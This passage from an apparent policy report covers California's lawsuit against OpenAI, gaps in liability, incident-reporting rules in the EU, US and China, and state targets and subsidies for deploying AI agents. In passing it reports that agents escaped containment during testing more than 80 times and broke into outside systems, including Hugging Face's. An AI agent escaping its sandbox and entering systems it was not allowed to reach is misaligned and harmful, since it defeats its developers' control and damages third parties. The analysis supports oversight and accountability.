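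The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state must persuade the court that the harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his statement.

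The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, since it rests largely on comparing OpenAI's statements with its own records. For the nuisance claim, the state must show that break-ins at a limited number of organisations harmed the general public. The state's argument relies heavily on what such agents could do next, for example to infrastructure, and a judge may require more than a risk of harm.

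OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, given Anthropic's incidents, but it is a weak legal defence, because a careful company had more reason to expect the problem if every laboratory has it.

California also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. The number comes from OpenAI, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a judge counted each occasion as one violation, at the $2,500 per violation the state is seeking, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person who read a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct.

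An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the penalties, because it would give a state court some control over AI development that no federal agency now has. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have no established standard for deciding what safe testing requires.

The suit may make companies more reluctant to disclose incidents, because the company's own count of its failures now appears in the California complaint against it. Under the EU's code, by contrast, a report is not an admission. A state can compel disclosure by subpoena, as Bonta's office did in October, but investigators have to know what to ask for. A law that required reports and limited how prosecutors could use them might produce better information but would also protect some careless developers.

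Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI even though the state had financial reasons not to. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that $366 billion in AI-related venture capital had gone to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An elected attorney general answers to voters and has no adoption target to meet, which may partly explain why the firmest American response came from a state.

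### Gaps in American liability law

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, *Just Security*, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models.

The main US federal computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal data. It is much harder to show that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, because OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep the agents contained. Prosecutors could look for a person who knew what the agents were doing and let them continue, but they may not find one.

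The Justice Department focuses on misuse, which is easier to address than a developer's failure to contain an agent. Neither its task force nor its December guidance makes such a failure an offence, so a developer's carelessness would mostly matter when prosecutors were already investigating another crime.

Victims can sue for negligence, but they must show that the developer owed them a duty, did not take reasonable care and caused a loss that the law compensates. A company that spent a week checking its servers may have no property damage to show, and some courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when the two sides had no prior relationship. The meaning of "reasonable care" is also unsettled, because nobody has agreed how to contain an agent that looks for ways out. The voluntary practices that NIST and the security agencies issued in October could help, since a court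 may ask why a developer ignored them.

An applicant refused by the bank's loan agent can sue the bank under lending law, but has no contract with the model's developer. The bank does have a contract with the developer, but it may limit the developer's liability. If the model caused the same unfair refusals at several banks, each bank might pay for its own violations while the developer paid little. Lending law would still protect the applicant, but it would put less pressure on the developer to fix the model.

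No general federal rule requires companies to report an agent's misbehaviour, although Clayton has suggested one. Until Congress or a regulator adopts such a rule, federal officials will depend on what companies choose to disclose and what states obtain through subpoenas.

### Reporting and recalls in China

China has strict rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, though they are not specific to agents. The CAC's measures, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical information infrastructure to report a relatively serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. Because software faults can count as a cause, the rules would probably apply if an agent brought down a bank's systems, even with no attacker involved, but probably not if it made unfair credit decisions while the systems ran normally.

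The Implementation Opinions would add recalls of agents in sensitive sectors and some reporting for lower-risk uses, but the agencies have not yet written the detailed rules. The EU already has a comparable power over models.

| | European Union | United States (federal) | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk | No general duty for AI incidents | Network operators, for serious cybersecurity incidents |
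| Deadline | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the code | None | One to four hours for most operators |
| Withdrawal or recall | The Commission can order it for a model | No general power | Planned for agents in sensitive sectors |

A four-hour deadline gets officials involved while they can still limit the damage, but it leaves little time to find out what went wrong. It also starts only when somebody notices the incident, so a shorter deadline would not have reduced the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach.

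The Brussels Times mentions the Chinese company Alibaba among those with cases similar to OpenAI's. A Chinese ministry can summon a company's managers and settle such a case without publishing anything, so it is hard to compare how often agents escape in China and elsewhere.

### Alerts across borders

An agent that escapes in California can reach a server in Sydney within seconds, but reporting duties usually don't extend across borders. Australia learned of its breach because OpenAI eventually chose to write to it. Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 could make such warnings more regular.

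After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese power company's systems, which Chinese officials might otherwise mistake for an attack by the US government. But each side would have to believe the other's explanation, and a government that had launched a real attack would also have reason to call it an accident. The two governments can also share only what they know, and the US government may not know about an incident because American developers have no general duty to report them.

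Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines, so a company could spend a month checking its facts, as OpenAI did before it wrote to Australia, and still claim to have kept its promise.

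Some of the delay in Australia arose because OpenAI emailed a public mailbox, and Services Australia then took five more days to tell the country's cyber agency. A list of officials whom developers can reach at any hour would be easy to maintain, and governments could draw it up without first agreeing on whether an escaped agent is a security threat or a faulty product.

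## Targets, subsidies and other support for deployment

The governments that want companies to report agents' failures also want more companies to use agents. China has gone furthest by setting numerical adoption goals, which provinces, cities and at least one industry regulator have echoed. The US government mostly buys AI for its own offices and looks for barriers to remove, and the European Commission has committed about €1 billion to AI adoption in general. Use of agents has grown quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of the growth any government caused.

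### How support is meant to change a company's decision

A medium-sized bank that bought an AI loan agent would have to pay for the model, connect the agent to old lending software and train employees to check its work, and the project might still fail.

A subsidy makes it cheaper for a bank to try an AI agent. This increases deployment if cost was holding the bank back, but if the bank would have bought the agent anyway, the state only pays part of the price. Cheap computing power and shared data mostly help developers, by letting small companies build agents that only large ones could otherwise afford. Public purchasing gives a developer its first big customer, and the bank can see how the agent performed in government use before risking its own money. Removing barriers can mean repealing a rule, writing a standard, or promising managers that they won't be punished for a failed trial.

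Officials want to report progress toward a deployment target, so they press the companies they own, supervise or fund to use AI agents. The target also gives developers reason to expect customers, but it gives the bank nothing directly.

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, used targets, subsidies and other support in its "AI+" policy, published on 26 August 2025. It promised public funding and purchasing, more computing power, better datasets and a network of national pilot bases where companies can try out AI. It also called for rules that tolerate failed trials, which matters most in state firms, where managers who lose public money can expect to be questioned about it. The policy encourages the widespread use of agents in several sectors, including finance.

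### China's 70 and 90 per cent targets

The "AI+" policy set a goal of more than 70 per cent adoption of new-generation smart devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls such targets "lofty". In October 2026 the Communist Party's cyberspace commission made the adoption rate one of 12 main indicators in its five-year plan for digital development, ITHome reported. The plan uses a 2025 baseline of 40 per cent and keeps the 2030 goal.

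It is unclear outside the government exactly what these percentages measure. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan does not specify how officials calculate the combined figure. The State Council named no denominator, although news reports sometimes describe the 2027 goal as a share of enterprises. The Chinese wording also ends with "and other applications", so the list of things to count is open-ended.

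A made-up town of 1,000 residents shows how much this matters. In it, 800 people use the internet, close to China's rate of 80.1 per cent in 2025, given in Xinhua's *China proposes basic establishment of national blockchain network by 2030* (2026). Of these, 600 own a new smart device, and 200 of those 600 also use an agent. The town has 50 companies, 20 of which use agents.

| What officials count | Calculation | Adoption rate |
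| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet users with a smart device or an agent | 600 ÷ 800 | 75% |
| Residents with a smart device or an agent | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Companies that use an agent | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% |
| Internet users who use an agent | 200 ÷ 800 | 25% |
| Residents who use an agent | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |

On the first count the town has already passed the 2027 target. On the last it is not a third of the way there.

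The published statistics vary just as widely. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the NDRC puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 per cent, while the survey cited earlier found that 40.3 per cent of Chinese enterprises used agents in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China's active AI agents projected to reach 197 million by 2030* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC and the computer maker Inspur of 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026. Even their forecast of 197 million for 2030 amounts to about one agent for every seven people. One agent can serve many users, so the forecast doesn't rule out 90 per cent adoption, but it suggests that devices will have to supply much of the total.

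Industry insiders quoted by the Economic Information Daily, a state newspaper, expect AI phones and computers to outsell other models in China in 2026. If owning an AI phone is enough to count, people replacing old phones could meet much of the target, whether or not they use the new phone's AI features.

Lower levels of government have adopted the figure regardless. Chongqing put "over 90 per cent" into its AI development plan (2026) in July, and the north-eastern province of Jilin did the same in November, according to Yicai (2026). The national broadcasting regulator set a higher goal of at least 95 per cent AI penetration in its industry by 2030, ITHome reported. Chongqing and Jilin have quite different economies, so they probably did not arrive at 90 per cent independently.

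### Nineteen scenarios and a thousand industrial agents

The Implementation Opinions are more specific about what the agents should do. In Chinese policy a "scenario" is a use for which the state wants suppliers and customers to come together. The document has 19:

| Field | Uses |
| --- | --- |
| Scientific research (2) | Running and analysing experiments; software and product design |
| Industry (5) | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; farming; finance |
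| Consumption (3) | Phones, cars and other devices; culture and tourism; shops, hotels and restaurants |
| Public welfare (4) | Education; healthcare; employment services; online information |
| Social governance (5) | Government services; courts; public safety; city management; public tenders |

The agencies seem more confident about some of these scenarios than others. In the Geopolitechs translation, all five industrial items begin with a promise to "develop" or improve agents, or something similar, while eight of the nine items on welfare and governance begin with "explore". Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, similarly expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because they can measure the gains, and warns against rushing into it in education, healthcare and public administration. Some of the scenarios serve the state's political purposes. The item on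 online information includes agents for "public opinion guidance", which in official Chinese usage means steering what people read and discuss.

The agencies want to bring buyers and sellers together through app stores for agents, matchmaking events and competitions in which companies bid to solve a stated problem. They also want organisations in important sectors to open their operations and share data for pilot projects. Such access could help a developer more than cash because an agent for scheduling trains, for example, is hard to build without a railway to test it on.

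Manufacturing has its own targets. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the industry ministry issued with seven other agencies, calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents by 2027, along with 500 typical applications, 100 high-quality datasets and 1,000 model companies for others to copy. The ministry also asks large, centrally controlled state firms to go first and provide places to use agents on a large scale.

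*AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the telecoms company ZTE has more than 80 agents at one manufacturing base in Nanjing. Thirteen such factories would reach China's goal of 1,000 "high-level" agents if every agent counted. The target is therefore meaningful only if officials apply "high-level" strictly. The 500 applications may be a better test, because a factory manager can check whether a solution that worked elsewhere also works in their plant.

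### Who pays for adoption

The best-known local subsidies are the OpenClaw grants of up to 10 million yuan in Shenzhen's Longgang district and up to 5 million in Wuxi. Longgang's figure was in a draft, and neither figure shows how much the government paid out. Other cities gave computing credits and cash rewards, according to *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. MIIT encourages local governments to give manufacturers "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which the companies can spend only on running or renting AI.

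Vouchers are harder to misuse than cash, but small ones provide only enough tokens to persuade someone to try an agent, not to run a business on one. For example, a state-backed platform gave OpenClaw users 10 million free tokens. CFR estimates that an agent uses hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens on a single task, so the gift would cover between a handful and several dozen tasks. ZTE's Nanjing base, which uses more than 9 billion tokens a day in its supply chain operations, would use up 10 million in about a minute and a half.

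Companies have spent far more on attracting consumers. People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* describes how Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others have put tens of billions of yuan into subsidising AI services, including very cheap milk tea for people who ordered it through an AI assistant. Longgang's maximum grant is 10 million yuan. State support probably matters more in factories, where no technology company is offering comparable subsidies.

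### American support without a target

The US government seems to have set no national target for the use of agents. CAISI instead planned to ask companies what was stopping them from using agents, in sessions scheduled from April 2026. Each session was to focus on agents in one sector, and the sessions were to lead to "concrete projects to spur confident adoption in key sectors", according to NIST. A bank might say, for example, that it does not know what evidence its supervisor would accept before letting an agent approve loans. An agreed test might solve that problem, but a subsidy would not. The weakness of this method is that the companies most likely to attend are those that want to sell or use agents, while people whom an agent might refuse a loan are harder to invite.

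The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It proposed regulatory sandboxes with relaxed rules for companies that share their results, and it asked NIST to help measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as healthcare and farming.

The federal government is also a large customer. In August 2025 its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for $1 each for a year. The companies were subsidising the government, presumably hoping that civil servants would get used to their products. Less than seven months later, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

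The budget office's April 2025 memo on federal use of AI, M-25-21, required large agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to adoption. It also gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses, which include decisions about access to credit. The safeguards included testing before deployment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to stop any use that did not comply unless they obtained a waiver. These requirements would apply to a federal agency that used an agent to decide on its own loans, but the memo requires nothing of private banks.

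CFR thinks trust is the larger problem in the United States. It cites a YouGov poll in which 68 per cent of Americans said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf. It recommends open-source models with independent testing based on NIST's standards, and places where developers can experiment safely.

### The European Union's Apply AI Strategy

The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, adopted in October 2025, commits about €1 billion to the use of AI in the public sector and in industries from healthcare and carmaking to farming and defence. The money, a little over €2 per resident, comes from existing EU programmes such as Horizon Europe. Agents are a small part of the strategy. The Commission plans to support "agentic AI" designed for sectors such as manufacturing, the environment and pharmaceuticals, but the €1 billion is for AI in general, with no headline sum for agents.

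In the strategy, the Commission also asks organisations to take an "AI first" approach, meaning that they consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, while weighing its risks. It is turning its network of digital innovation hubs into centres where small companies can get advice and try out tools. Some small companies may find this more useful than a grant that they would need a consultant to apply for.

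Much larger sums are intended for computing power. Through the InvestAI initiative, launched in February 2025, the Commission aims to mobilise €200 billion, of which €150 billion was to come from private investors. The total includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. The Commission also announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. These measures would help European companies build the models inside agents, but would do little for organisations, such as banks, that do not know how to supervise an agent.

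The case for such spending rests partly on technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The Apply AI Strategy encourages public bodies to buy European, especially open-source products. This preference gained a better justification than ordinary protectionism in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models and European customers lost both overnight. Buying from a European supplier would not protect a hospital from that risk if the supplier's agent ran on an American model, so the preference has to cover the model as well as the company selling the agent.

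The EU also has a combined adoption target, which is for at least 75 per cent of its companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company can therefore count towards it without using AI. Unlike the Chinese target, it has a stated denominator, and the EU's statistics office publishes a separate figure for AI. About 20 per cent of companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier.

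### What is known about results

Chinese companies report large gains from agents. At ZTE's base, agents plan the movement of materials between more than 100,000 storage locations, and the distance travelled each month to collect them has fallen from over 400,000 metres to about 160,000. An employee of the dairy company Mengniu with no programming background built an agent that helps diagnose sick cattle, and the company says assessing a case at one farm now takes two hours instead of a day and a half. The figures are the companies' own, and both examples were reported by Xinhua, a state news agency with little reason to cover failed deployments.

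Broader evidence is less encouraging. In a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG, also cited by Xinhua, 88 per cent of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24 per cent reported a return on investment across several uses of AI. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the information industry, attributes the low returns to agents being unreliable on long tasks, which keeps companies from using them in their core operations.

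Social pressure can also inflate use. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire an employee for using it, while many Chinese companies might fire one for not using it. He was probably exaggerating, but if people run agents to please a manager, the number of users is a poor measure of how useful the agents are.

Even where agents help, the benefit may not be due to government support. The share of Chinese enterprises using them more than doubled between the end of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but in the same period models also improved a great deal, technology companies gave away services, and OpenClaw became a craze. CFR points to another cause that predates the "AI+" policy: Tencent and Alibaba own payment, messaging and shopping apps, so they can give an agent access to all of them at once.

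Installation figures for OpenClaw, though a rough measure, suggest that subsidizing one popular product does not secure a lasting lead. In mid-March, during the wave of local subsidies, China had 85,000 active installations and the United States had 48,900, according to data from the security company SecurityScorecard cited by CFR. By September the United States was ahead. The reversal does not show that Chinese users gave up on agents, since some had probably moved to products such as Tencent's WorkBuddy.

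A government could learn more about the effects of its subsidies by comparing similar companies. If a city had vouchers for 500 factories and 1,000 applicants, it could allocate the vouchers by lottery and check a year later how many factories in each group still used agents and whether their costs had fallen. This would be cheap, since the city is handing out the vouchers anyway. China's State Council calls for "AI social experiments", but as part of social governance rather than as a test of its subsidies.

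### Do targets reward deployment before controls are ready?

When the three Chinese agencies published their policy on agents, an official from the internet regulator said the policy would let development and security "reinforce each other". This claim has some merit. Zhong counts security among the reasons companies hold back, so better controls should bring in more customers. Promotion can also produce better controls. More than 30 national pilot bases are supposed to turn trial results into standards, and it is difficult to write a good standard for factory agents before any factory has used an agent. A voucher or a place in a state-supported app store could also depend on passing a security test.

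Critics argue that officials with a 2027 deadline for adoption and no equivalent deadline for controls will tend to deploy first. The dates support this argument. The State Council set its adoption goals in August 2025, and Longgang drafted its subsidies in March 2026, days before the national emergency team warned about OpenClaw's security settings. The mandatory safety standard for agents was still being drafted in early December. Europe has a milder version of the same problem, because the Commission is funding adoption while the AI Act's high-risk rules are on hold.

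The best evidence for the critics is the list of indicators in China's five-year digital plan. The 12 indicators reported by ITHome include internet access, mobile base stations, patents, cross-border online trade and the adoption rate for devices and agents. None measures security incidents, tested agents or complaints. The plan has a chapter of security tasks, but a province could meet every numerical goal with agents that are easy to hijack.

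Guangming Online reports that the office of the cyberspace commission, which is the same body as the CAC, will coordinate the plan and monitor progress. The CAC also leads the work on agents' security. Having both roles could help, since an agency that sees figures on both progress and security can slow deployment in a province whose agents keep leaking data. It could also make the CAC reluctant to publish bad news about a programme it is responsible for.

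This evidence does not prove that targets have caused unsafe deployment. Agencies and state firms restricted OpenClaw on office computers despite the "AI+" goals, so officials can resist the pressure to deploy when their own data is at risk. The American memo on federal AI shows that a government can promote a technology and set a date for safeguards in the same document. The critics are right about the design of the Chinese targets, and the remedy is fairly simple. Officials could count an agent only after it has passed a test, and publish the failures next to the adoption rate. The agencies have promised indicators specifically for agents, which would be the obvious place to introduce these changes.

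For a bank's loan agent, a useful indicator might be how often employees reverse its refusals when they check a random sample. The bank would meet a target based only on adoption as soon as it started using the agent.
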